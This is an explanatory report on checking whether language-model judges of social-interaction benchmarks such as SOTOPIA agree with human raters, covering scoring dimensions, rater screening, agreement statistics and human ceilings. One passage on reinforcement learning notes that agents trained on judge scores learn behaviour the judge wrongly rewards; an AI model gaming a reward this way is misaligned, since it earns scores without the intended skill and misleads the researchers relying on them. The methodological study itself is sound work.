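# Validating automated LLM judges of social interaction against human ratings

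## Social-interaction benchmarks and their automated judges

Social-interaction benchmarks test how well a language model deals with other parties in a conversation. The model plays a character who has to negotiate, persuade, comfort or cooperate with someone, or withhold information from them, and the benchmark scores its performance. Earlier tests of social understanding mostly asked the model fixed questions, such as what a character in a story believes. Such questions have right answers and are easy to mark, but they show little about whether a model can hold its position through fifteen turns of haggling. Interactive benchmarks do show this, but they are harder to mark, and a second language model now usually does the marking.

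In this report, an *agent* is a language model, or occasionally a person, that plays a character and receives a score. An *episode* is one complete interaction between agents. The *judge* is the language model that reads the finished episode and scores each agent against written instructions. A *rater* is a person who does the same job on the same episode. The question is whether the judge's scores can replace the raters', and much of the evidence comes from a single benchmark.

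### The SOTOPIA environment

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced *SOTOPIA*, a text-based environment. They had GPT-4 write 40 characters and 90 scenarios, then checked and corrected the results by hand. Each character has an age, an occupation, personality traits, values, a way of making decisions and a secret, such as having leaked research data to a foreign government. Each scenario gives the characters a shared context and each of them a private goal. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's full profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

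The agents take turns interacting through text. On each turn, an agent can speak, make a non-verbal gesture such as a smile or a hug, take a physical action such as playing music or calling the police, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the team chose because people normally finished within it.

Then comes the scoring, on seven separate qualities, or *dimensions*:

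| Dimension | Range | What the score should reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in line with its character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it gained information that was new and important to it |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept private facts and intentions private |
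| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its tie to the other character, and its own standing, got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke social norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost in money, goods or longer-term prospects |

Secret and social rules can't score above zero because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and lawful behaviour as a baseline that earns no points. Many papers also report an overall score, which *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines as the plain average of the seven dimensions. This average can range from about −4.3 to 5.7, so 3.3 is a good score. In practice, some dimensions affect the average much more than others. In the 2023 results for GPT-4 agents, believability alone makes up about 40 percent of the sum, while secret and social rules are both within 0.15 of zero.

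### One judgement, step by step

In one SOTOPIA scenario, a person is selling an antique chair for 100 dollars to an interested buyer. The buyer's private goal is to pay 80 dollars and the seller's is to get 90, so no price satisfies both. The rest of this episode is invented. The buyer opens at 80. The seller praises the original upholstery and asks 95. The buyer points out a loose leg, and the seller comes down to 88. The buyer then admits to having planned to spend no more than 80, but offers 84 in cash, and the seller accepts. Zhou and colleagues saw GPT-4 agents open at exactly their own target, as this buyer does. This is poor bargaining because the price can only rise from there.

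The judge now receives the scenario, both character profiles, every turn, and both private goals. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for scoring goal completion with a typical layout, in which the conversation history comes first, then each agent's name and goal, then the instructions. Raters in the 2023 study saw the same information as the judge. This is sensible, because nobody can tell how far the buyer succeeded without knowing the buyer's 80-dollar target. But it gives the judge and the raters knowledge that the agents lacked. Each agent's prompt listed the other side's goal as "Unknown", so the buyer had no way of knowing that the seller was aiming for 90.

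For every dimension the instructions ask for reasoning first and a number second. On goal completion, the judge must restate the agent's goal, analyse how far the agent achieved it, and only then return an integer. On relationship, it must establish how the two characters stood before the conversation, how they stand afterwards, and whether anyone's reputation changed. Believability has two parts: naturalness (does the agent mix up its own identity, echo the other speaker for no reason, or overdo the politeness?) and consistency with the character's traits. The output is a structured record with one block per agent, and each block holds seven written justifications, each with its integer. For the chair it might look like this:

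| Dimension | Reason given | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | The price missed the buyer's target by 4 dollars and the seller's by 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Believability | Both haggle naturally and stay in character | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | The buyer learns about the upholstery, the seller about the leg | 3 | 2 |
| Secret | The buyer gave away the 80-dollar limit | −2 | 0 |
| Relationship | Two strangers part on good terms | 1 | 1 |
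| Social rules | No breach | 0 | 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | A chair below the asking price; cash for an unwanted chair | 1 | 1 |

Buyer and seller both average 2.7, although one of them did better on price and the other kept its intentions to itself.

Some of these integers follow guidance that Zhou and colleagues wrote for their raters. Merely reaching an agreement scores 0 or 1 for relationship, because a 5 is for strangers who become best friends. A free pizza is worth one financial point. Wang and colleagues showed raters for *SOTOPIA-π* a sample rating in which a character persuades a friend to watch a comedy and offers to buy the friend a bubble tea. The character scores 9 for the goal, 3 for the relationship and −1 for the cost of the tea. The printed instructions for the 2023 judge contain no such worked examples and mostly explain what the ends of each scale mean.

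The −2 for secret is the most debatable entry. The instructions cover "secretive intentions" as well as secrets, so a judge could follow them correctly and either count the disclosed limit as a leak or treat naming a limit as ordinary bargaining and return 0.

### Why there is no answer key, and why a model does the marking

A short program could check only the price in this episode, not whether missing a target by 4 dollars deserves a 7 rather than a 5. Most scenarios have no price. In one, an agent must get a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call, and in another, two friends both need the same blanket. Relationship scores are even harder to check, because the characters are fictional and their relationship exists only in the transcript.

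He, Zhou and Sap (2026) point out in *SocialGym* that most social interactions have no objective ground truth, so evaluations often rely on judges, which they call costly, subjective and noisy. They instead use 22 games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolves, in which the rules determine who wins. This solves the scoring problem for games, but not for interactions such as apologies, consolations and quarrels.

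Without an answer key, the natural standard is human judgment, which is slow to collect. Zhou and colleagues paid raters $12.40 an hour. Rating an episode took 10 to 15 minutes, and each episode needed two raters. At those rates, rating all 450 tasks for a single pairing of agents takes 150 to 225 hours and costs roughly $1,900 to $2,800. Comparing several agents with several partners multiplies that cost. For *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues collected human ratings of only 28 conversations per agent because rating the full set of tasks was too expensive. An automated judge needs one model call per episode and can apply the same instructions to every episode.

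### What the scores are for

The judge was first used to rank models. In the 2023 study, it gave GPT-4 agents an average of 7.62 for goal completion, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 6.45 and two openly available models, Llama-2-70b-chat at 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat at 4.10. Later benchmarks have reused the scales. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), for instance, scores agents on goal completion and believability across long series of episodes.

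Researchers also use judge scores to select training data. For *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues had agents hold ten conversations on each of a set of new tasks, and GPT-4 scored every conversation for goal completion. They then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on the highest-scoring conversations. They kept at least the two best per task for each side when training it to imitate GPT-4 agents, and the top fifth when training it on its own conversations.

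More recent work uses the scores in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn a higher numerical reward. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had GPT-5 score each participant on all seven dimensions at the end of a conversation and used the combined score as the reward. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) describes a way to break the judgement of a whole episode down into rewards for single utterances. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) takes its reward from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Because the agent learns whatever raises the score, it also learns behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards, whereas an error in a ranking only misplaces a model. Wang and colleagues, in their work on adaptive social learning, tried to limit this problem by taking rewards from Qwen2.5-72B and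 final scores from a different model, GPT-4o.

### What a comparison with raters can establish

To validate an automated judge, researchers have human raters score a sample of episodes under the same instructions, then measure how closely the two sets of scores match. A close match on goal completion supports the claim that the judge's score is a fair guide to how people would score similar episodes. A research group can then score thousands of episodes by machine and pay people to read a few hundred.

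Agreement between an automated judge and human raters does not show that the raters were right. Both read the same transcript with the same hindsight and definitions, so a mistake they share will raise their agreement. For example, if both tend to reward any deal that ends pleasantly, they will agree in favoring a seller who sold a chair for far too little. Their agreement would not show whether that agent would do well with a real customer. Testing that requires a result that depends on neither the judge nor the raters, and few social scenarios provide one.

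Later papers also tend to cite validation results more broadly than the results support. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed strongly with human raters on goal completion but weakly on secret-keeping, and they recommended using it as a judge only for some dimensions and "with some caution". *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* cites their study to justify automated judging of believability too, although agreement on believability was much weaker than on goal completion.

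The judge model has also changed. The 2023 study tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which various papers have since replaced with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues scored their best Qwen-based agent with three different judges on SOTOPIA's harder scenarios. Its goal completion score was 7.85 with GPT-4o, 7.31 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.58 with Llama 3.1 70B. All three judges ranked it above the same rival agent, but its absolute score varied by more than a point depending on the judge. Wang and colleagues warn that nobody had checked the two alternative judges against human ratings on SOTOPIA.

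Judges built on stronger models still appear to need validation against human ratings. For *SocialArena* (2026), three human experts labelled 152 samples from a new test of social intelligence, choosing among four labels for each. A human evaluator matched the experts' labels 84 percent of the time, while four recent judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched them 43 to 45 percent of the time.

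## How human ratings are collected and how far raters agree

An LLM judge's agreement with human ratings means little unless we know who the raters were, what they saw, and how closely they agreed with each other. If one rater gives a quarrel a 3 and another gives it a 7, no judge can match both, and a judge that matches their average may do so by chance.

### The SOTOPIA rating study

Zhou and colleagues collected human ratings for 222 episodes (their main text rounds this to 200). Language models played both characters in 180 of them, and people played one or both in the other 42. They excluded MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of their four models, from the human evaluation. This probably made agreement harder to reach, since it is easy to agree that a very bad agent did badly.

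Two raters read each episode, scored both characters on all seven dimensions using an 11-position slider, and wrote a reason for every score. In total, the raters gave 6,216 scores, which took 74 to 111 hours. The instructions defined each dimension, gave examples of good and bad ratings, and reminded raters that the characters had not known each other's goals. Many of the examples showed what a particular score meant. For social rules, for instance, −10 was for a serious crime, so a rater who gave −8 to a man for taking more than his fair share of some possessions had misread the scale.

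Raters did not know whether a person or a model was playing a character. They may sometimes have guessed, because GPT-4 wrote 45.5 words per turn in its conversations with people, while people wrote 16.8.

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates first took a paid test in which they rated a sample episode. The team compared their scores with its own "ground truth" scores and rejected anyone whose scores correlated poorly. Two team members also read the candidates' written reasons to check whether they had followed the guidelines. Of 235 candidates, 43 passed. During the main study, the team inspected the quarter of ratings with the lowest agreement in each batch, and had episodes rated again if the written reasons ignored the guidelines.

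Zhou and colleagues report 84.85 percent pairwise agreement and a kappa of 0.503. Kappa measures agreement after a deduction for matches that would happen by chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. They calculated it after merging the 11 points of each scale into five bins of equal width. The 0.503 is the plain average of seven very different figures:

| Dimension | Kappa, 3 bins | Kappa, 4 bins | Kappa, 5 bins | Pairwise agreement rate |
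|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.503 | 0.398 | 0.382 | 91.6% |
| Believability | 0.451 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 78.6% |
| Knowledge | 0.417 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 74.6% |
| Secret | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 76.6% |
| Relationship | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.161 | 94.9% |
| Social rules | 0.837 | 0.775 | 0.746 | 81.4% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.714 | 97.1% |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.535 | 0.503 | 85.0% |

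The number of bins matters because this kappa gives no credit for near misses. Suppose two raters give an agent 7 and 9 for its goal. With three bins, both scores fall in the top bin and count as agreement, but with five they fall in neighbouring bins and count as disagreement, just as 0 and 10 would. Going from three bins to five cuts the kappa for believability by more than half. Zhou and colleagues headlined the lowest of the three averages, though they could have used 0.595.

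Based on the five-bin kappas, two raters chose the same bin about 51 percent of the time for goal completion, 36 percent for believability and 33 percent for relationship, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The relationship figure may be low partly because of where the bins fall. Five equal bins on a scale from −5 to 5 have a boundary at 1, and raters gave the three models average relationship scores between 0.96 and 1.86, so many pairs of almost identical scores probably fell on opposite sides of that boundary.

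The 84.85 percent figure is harder to use because Zhou and colleagues do not define it. It can't be how often raters gave the same score or chose the same bin. For relationship it is 94.9 percent, although raters chose the same bin only a third of the time, and for secret it is 76.6 percent, although they chose the same bin 96 percent of the time.

### High agreement about rare events

The kappa of 0.950 for secret is high mostly because agents rarely leaked anything. Raters gave the three models average secret scores between −0.18 and −0.37, on a scale that goes down to −10, so nearly every rating was probably 0 or close to it. Zhou and colleagues used Randolph's version of kappa, which assumes that a rater who guesses would pick every bin equally often, so two raters who both answer 0 almost every time get a kappa close to 1.

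The same pattern of ratings can score very low on a different measure. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied how often chatbots behave in human-like ways, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood. They had 37 professional raters mark whether each behaviour was present in 924 dialogue turns, with three raters per turn. For explicit references to a relationship between user and chatbot, raters agreed 95.57 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which estimates chance agreement from how often raters gave each answer, was only 0.101. Randolph's formula would give 0.91 for the same percentage. The raters agreed that the behaviour was usually absent, but there is little sign that they agreed on when it was present. SOTOPIA's 0.950 could have the same problem.

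The remedy is to choose episodes that contain the rare behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately over-sampled rare behaviours, though most were still absent far more often than present. Over-sampling means that the agreement figures no longer describe an ordinary mix of conversations. A random sample like SOTOPIA's preserves that mix but provides little evidence about leaks. It also makes a judge hard to assess on leaks, because low variation in human scores is enough by itself to lower their correlation with the judge's, as *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) notes.

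### What screening does to the reference

Screening raters by how closely their scores correlate with the researchers' own removes both people who click at random and careful people who read social situations differently. The correlation alone can't be used to distinguish the two groups. The raters' written reasons help, but two members of the same team read those as well. The 43 raters who remained after 82 percent of candidates had dropped out represented people who see these conversations roughly as Zhou and colleagues do. Since the team also wrote the judge's instructions, agreement with these raters shows that the judge can apply the team's reading of its own scales. How well it would agree with the other 192 candidates is unknown.

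Rechecking the ratings with the lowest agreement probably also made the agreement figures somewhat higher than they would otherwise have been. Only disagreements could trigger a correction, so when two raters made the same mistake, nobody looked at their ratings again.

A correlation test doesn't measure how strict a rater is, so someone who scores everything two points below the team correlates perfectly with it and passes. The 43 raters covered 444 readings, about ten each, so an episode's score depends partly on whether its two raters were strict or lenient.

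Other studies check for attention in ways that depend less on the researchers' opinions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether crowd workers understood the task of labelling themes in community discussions. They first had 15 or 20 people label each quote in a set, then used only the quotes on which nearly everyone agreed as test questions. A worker who fails such a question has probably not understood the task, and nobody is penalised for an unusual view of a difficult case.

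### How noisy two raters are

The mean of two ratings is only slightly less noisy than a single rating. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many points apart their raters were, but suppose that individual scores for an episode have a standard deviation of 1.5 around the average opinion. The mean of two raters then has a standard error of 1.5/√2, or about 1.1 points, so an episode with a human score of 6 could easily get a 5 or a 7 from a larger panel. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take nine raters.

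This noise also limits how well any judge can appear to do. If single raters correlate with each other at 0.5, the reliability of a two-rater mean is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Even a judge that always returned the average rating of a huge panel would then correlate with the two-rater mean at only √0.67, or about 0.82. The noise is much less of a problem for comparing agents. Averaging over a hundred episodes shrinks the 1.1-point error to about a tenth of a point, though it does not remove any strictness that the raters share.

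Two raters who disagree can't settle a score by majority vote. If they give an agent 3 and 9, the human score is the average, 6, which neither rater chose. A third rating would suggest whether one of them made a mistake or people really disagree about the episode. With three raters per turn, Ibrahim and colleagues could take a majority vote. They could also compare one randomly chosen rater with the judge and the other two with each other, so that no rater counted toward both agreement figures on the same turn.

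A mean reaches the top or bottom of a scale only if every rater gives that score. Human averages therefore tend to bunch towards the middle, and a single judge can look extreme beside them. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compares a judge's scores for bias with the mean, median and maximum of several people's scores. People gave higher scores than the judge when its scores were low, and slightly lower scores when its scores were high. The overall trend was the same for all three summaries, so the choice of summary did not affect whether the judge and raters broadly agreed in this study.

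### Rating an episode or approving a score

SOTOPIA's raters produced their own scores. A cheaper design shows people the judge's score and asks whether they agree. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a benchmark in which an agent joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, and must work out a hidden rule from how the others behave and what gets them penalised. The agent writes down what it thinks the rule is, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores this from 1 to 7 against the real rule.

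To check this judge, Li and colleagues recruited 31 people online and excluded one who had answered unusually fast. The other 30 each reviewed ten statements, giving 300 ratings in total. For each statement, they saw the real rule, the agent's version, and the judge's score and reasons, then said how strongly they agreed with the judge. They strongly agreed in 37.0 percent of cases, agreed in 32.7 percent, were neutral in 16.7 percent, and disagreed or strongly disagreed in 13.7 percent.

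These answers measure approval of the judge's score. A person who would have given a statement 5 could still agree with a judge who gave it 6, because 6 is defensible. If that happened every time, independent ratings would show that the judge was a point too generous, but approval ratings would show complete agreement. The answers also don't record whether the people who gave the 41 ratings against the judge thought its score was too high or too low. Li and colleagues don't report how well people would agree with each other on the 7-point scale, so there is nothing to compare the 70 percent approval with.

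The damage is limited in NormGym because each statement can be checked against a real rule, and the main results depend on whether the agent finished its task without breaking the rule, which can be determined without a judge. A relationship score in SOTOPIA has no such check, so the judge's score would be the only measure available.

Seeing that number first may also change what people think. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring. People's numerical estimates drift towards the first value they see, even if it carries no information. Schroeder and colleagues tested a similar effect with 410 annotators. Some labelled quotes without help, while others first saw labels suggested by a language model. In some conditions the suggestions appeared as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and in another the interface highlighted them in advance. Annotators followed the suggestions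 so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the team graded the models against these labels, the models scored significantly better than against labels from unaided annotators.

The annotators were still paying attention, since they failed test questions no more often than the unaided group and worked no faster. They also felt more confident in their answers. Their task was choosing themes, not scoring conversations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to NormGym or SOTOPIA. The direction probably does, and NormGym's reviewers read the judge's arguments as well as its verdict. Collecting human scores before anyone sees the judge's guards against this influence. The judge should also score without seeing the human scores, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise the independence of automated judges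 too.

### Crowd workers, experts and participants

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but they can miss what specialists notice. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The ratings covered 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes. The experts' agreement, measured with a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across questions, with a median of 0.58. Crowd workers were less reliable. Expert–expert and expert–crowd agreement had a correlation of only 0.17 across the questions, so the questions that were hard for crowd workers were often not the ones that were hard for experts. Kumar and colleagues point out that crowd workers tend not to read complex guidelines,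 and that most people are unaware of the finer points of comforting someone.

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. Agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether it explored the other person's experience. It was lower on whether a supporter had shown understanding by paraphrasing (0.43) and on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). Transcripts don't record intentions, so raters have to guess at them. The experts also gave closely overlapping scores to questions meant to be separate, such as whether a reply would make someone feel "validated" or "affirmed", so good agreement on nine such questions is much weaker evidence than good agreement on nine independent ones.

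Several of those questions ask an outsider to predict how the person receiving support would feel. Researchers could ask that person directly, since participants know whether a reply comforted or annoyed them and a rater can't tell this from a transcript. But participants' expectations also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. Changes in how useful and intelligent people found the model were associated with whether it had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires. The quality of the work they had produced with it barely predicted these changes (−0.01 and 0.11).

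That comparison has a weakness, because a noisy measure of quality will predict little even if quality matters. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human raters' grades at only 0.301, about the same as the raters' correlation with each other (0.298). The grades weren't pure noise, since they separated stronger models from weaker ones. Morabito and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on users' opinions should hide the model's identity or measure expectations alongside the ratings. SOTOPIA's outside raters avoid most of this problem, but they didn't take part in the conversations they rated.

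### When disagreement is legitimate

People can agree closely when a question has a right answer. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* reports a kappa of 0.902 between two annotators who, working blind, judged whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. Agreement on ratings of social behaviour is rarely that high, and more careful raters would close only part of the gap.

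Some disagreements are mistakes, such as giving a relationship score of 5 because two strangers settled on a price. Better examples and screening can fix those. Others come from unclear instructions, such as whether naming a spending limit counts as leaking a secret, and the researchers can fix those by deciding on a rule. The rest are differences of opinion, which a rule would only hide. In one of SOTOPIA's examples of a good rating, a character loses points for continuing to negotiate after his partner had offered him pizza and dessert, on the grounds that he should have given in out of respect. Plenty of people would call that ordinary haggling between friends. Raters who have studied the example will tend to agree that it was rude, so kappa will rise without anyone having found out what most people think.

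For episodes like this one, the spread of individual scores matters as well as the average. If half the raters give 0 and half give −2, a judge that gives −1 matches their average exactly but doesn't match any individual rater's score.

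## How agreement between judge and raters is calculated

In a validation study, each episode gets two scores, one from the judge and one from the raters, which is usually an average. Researchers commonly use half a dozen measures to summarize the agreement between these scores in one number. The same judge can do well on one measure and badly on another, because each measure leaves out some kind of error.

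### A judge that is always two points too high

Here are six invented episodes, scored for goal completion from 0 to 10. The judge gives each one exactly two points more than the raters. Suppose the benchmark counts a goal as achieved at 6 points or more.

| Episode | Raters | Judge | Raters' verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Fail | Fail |
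| 3 | 5 | 7 | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | Pass | Pass |

The judge ranks the episodes in the same order as the raters do, but it passes twice as many. The next table shows the results of the usual agreement measures for these scores. In the formulas, h is the raters' score, j is the judge's score, a bar marks a mean, and n is the number of episodes.

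| Measure | Formula | Result here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, r | Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)²] | 1 | Constant offsets, stretched or squeezed scales |
| Spearman correlation, ρ | Pearson's r, calculated on ranks | 1 | The same, and the size of the gaps between episodes |
| Cohen's kappa, κ | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) | −0.13 on exact scores, 0.40 on pass or fail | How far apart two different scores are |
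| Krippendorff's alpha, α | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | 0.66 | Who caused the disagreement |
| Mean absolute error | Σ abs(j − h) / n | 2 | Whether the judge is too high or too low |
| Judge offset | Σ(j − h) / n | +2 | Errors that cancel out |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Any rising line gives a perfect 1, so a judge that squeezed every score into the range from 6 to 8 could still score 1. Spearman's correlation measures only how well the order matches. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses it, with a correction for ties, because ratings are ordinal. A relationship score of 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good. The drawback is that neighboring episodes in the ranking count as one rank apart whether they are nearly identical or very different.

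A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human ratings and still be much higher or lower on average. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 human experts scored how well a model justified its advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the experts' mean, but they averaged 3.30, more than a point below the experts' average of 4.45. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects correlations from 13 studies, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. It advises readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately because correlation does not measure this kind of gap.

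Cohen's kappa compares Pₒ, the share of episodes on which the judge and rater give the same score, with Pₑ, the share expected by chance. It estimates Pₑ from how often each of them uses each score, unlike Randolph's version, which Zhou and colleagues used for SOTOPIA's raters. In the example, the judge and rater never give the same score, so kappa is slightly below zero. They agree on pass or fail in four of the six episodes, or 66.7 percent, compared with 44.4 percent expected by chance, so kappa for pass or fail is (0.667 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.444), or 0.40.

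Like Randolph's version, plain Cohen's kappa gives no credit for near misses. Quadratic-weighted kappa does, because it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and it gives the invented judge 0.68. The choice matters when most disagreements are small, as in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). On a five-level scale, the judge matched the combined score of five experts exactly on only 66.7 percent of 135 examples but was within one level on 98.5 percent, and the weighted kappa was 0.84.

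Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar idea. On a numerical scale, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same episode, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole data set. Here they are 4 and 11.6, which gives an alpha of 0.66. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits crowdsourced data. But if researchers add the judge to a panel of raters and calculate one alpha for everybody, a low value could come from the judge or from disagreement among the raters. A fairly high value doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts either, since a third of the verdicts in this example are wrong.

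The offset and the mean absolute error are both in points, which makes them easy to understand. They should appear together, because a judge that scores half the episodes three points too high and the other half three points too low has an offset of zero but a mean absolute error of 3.

### Single episodes and whole agents

So far each row has been an episode. Researchers can also average the scores of each agent first and then compare the averages. This gives *system-level* agreement, and it can be perfect when *episode-level* agreement is terrible. In this second invented example, three agents each take part in four episodes:

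| Agent | Raters' scores | Judge's scores | Raters' mean | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 8, 6 | 6, 9, 5, 8 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4, 7, 3, 6 | 6, 4, 7, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 5, 2 | 5, 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |

The judge gets each agent's average score right, so the system-level correlation is 1 and the judge would produce a correct leaderboard. Across the 12 episodes, however, the correlation is 0.08, and the judge is wrong by three points on average. Among the episodes of any one agent, the correlation is −0.9. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick an agent's best conversations as training data for *SOTOPIA-π*. If this judge were used the same way, it would mostly pick the agent's worst conversations.

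Svikhnushina and Pu (2023), in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, found a gap almost this wide in real data. They had an early GPT model score 2,200 conversations between people and 11 chatbots. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.274 for single conversations and 0.980 for the chatbots' averages. With about 200 conversations per chatbot, most of the random error in both columns averages out, but systematic error doesn't. A judge that scores every agent one point too high still ranks them correctly, but if it overrates only one of them, adding episodes won't correct the ranking.

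System-level figures also rest on very few data points. Svikhnushina and Pu's best-known result, a correlation of 0.954 on conversations with empathetic chatbots, comes from eight points, because each of the four chatbots counted once for happy situations and once for unhappy ones. Even if the eight points were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.99. The 0.954 was also the highest result from four different prompts, and the lowest was 0.651.

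Studies of rankings often report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of agents that the judge and raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889, with two misordered pairs, and two reached 0.667, with six, so they differed by only four pairs. All five results, including one of 0.167, were compatible with a judge whose errors are random, so the rankings alone couldn't show whether any judge was biased towards particular systems.

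### The human ceiling

Researchers compare a judge's episode-level correlation with the *human ceiling*, which is how much the raters agree with one another. They can calculate this ceiling in several ways that give very different numbers.

Suppose that each rating is the episode's real standing plus that rater's own noise, and that two single raters correlate at r₁. The mean of k raters then has a reliability of

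Rₖ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

which is the general form of the two-rater calculation in the previous section. A typical rater correlates with the mean of k other raters at √(r₁ × Rₖ). A judge with no error at all correlates with that mean at √Rₖ, the ceiling that *SCRIBE* (2026) uses. If r₁ is 0.5, the formulas give:

| Compared with | A typical rater | An error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.50 | 0.71 |
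| The mean of two raters | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| The mean of three raters | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| The mean of ten raters | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The rater in the middle column is equally good in every row, but the target gets better because averaging reduces the noise from individual raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows this effect in real ratings of spoken language tests, using an unusually large panel of 80 trained raters who scored the same 140 recordings. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, while one rater correlated with the panel average at 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion.

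A common mistake is to compare the judge with the raters' average but the raters with each other. In the managerial study, the experts correlated with one another at only 0.158, and the paper stresses that the judge's correlation with their mean was far higher. But by the formula above, a typical expert would correlate with the mean of the other 15 at about 0.34, so the fair benchmark is about twice the published one. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a case in which this mismatch changed the conclusion. When the judges were compared with the mean of three raters and the raters with each other, the judges scored above the human level on one measure of answer quality. When both were compared in the same way, the judges scored 0.418 and the humans 0.474.

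The fairest procedure leaves out one rater at a time. Researchers correlate that rater's scores with the mean of the other raters' scores, correlate the judge's scores with the same mean, and then average each correlation over all raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the average human correlation as the agreement level of a typical person, alongside a ceiling based on the reliability of the average rating.

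Even in a fair comparison, a judge can agree with raters better than a typical rater does, since its scores may be less noisy. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images that a judge had also scored. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.532 and 0.581, above the average kappa between two people. Its kappa with the majority label of the four was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two people. The single-person kappas show that the judge did at least as well as another rater would have. Most of the increase to 0.729 probably comes from the majority label being a better target than one person's labels.

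The ceiling also makes it risky to compare a judge's correlations across dimensions, because noisier human ratings would lower the correlation even for a judge that judged every dimension equally well. *Play Favorites* reports that judges matched people better on the dimensions where people agreed more, and concludes that the same dimensions are hard for both. That may be right, but noisier ratings on some dimensions could also produce this pattern.

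### Why similar episodes lower a correlation

A correlation depends on how much the episodes differ as well as on the judge's accuracy. If the judge's error is random, with a standard deviation of σₑ, and the episodes' human scores have a standard deviation of σₕ, then

r = σₕ / √(σₕ² + σₑ²)

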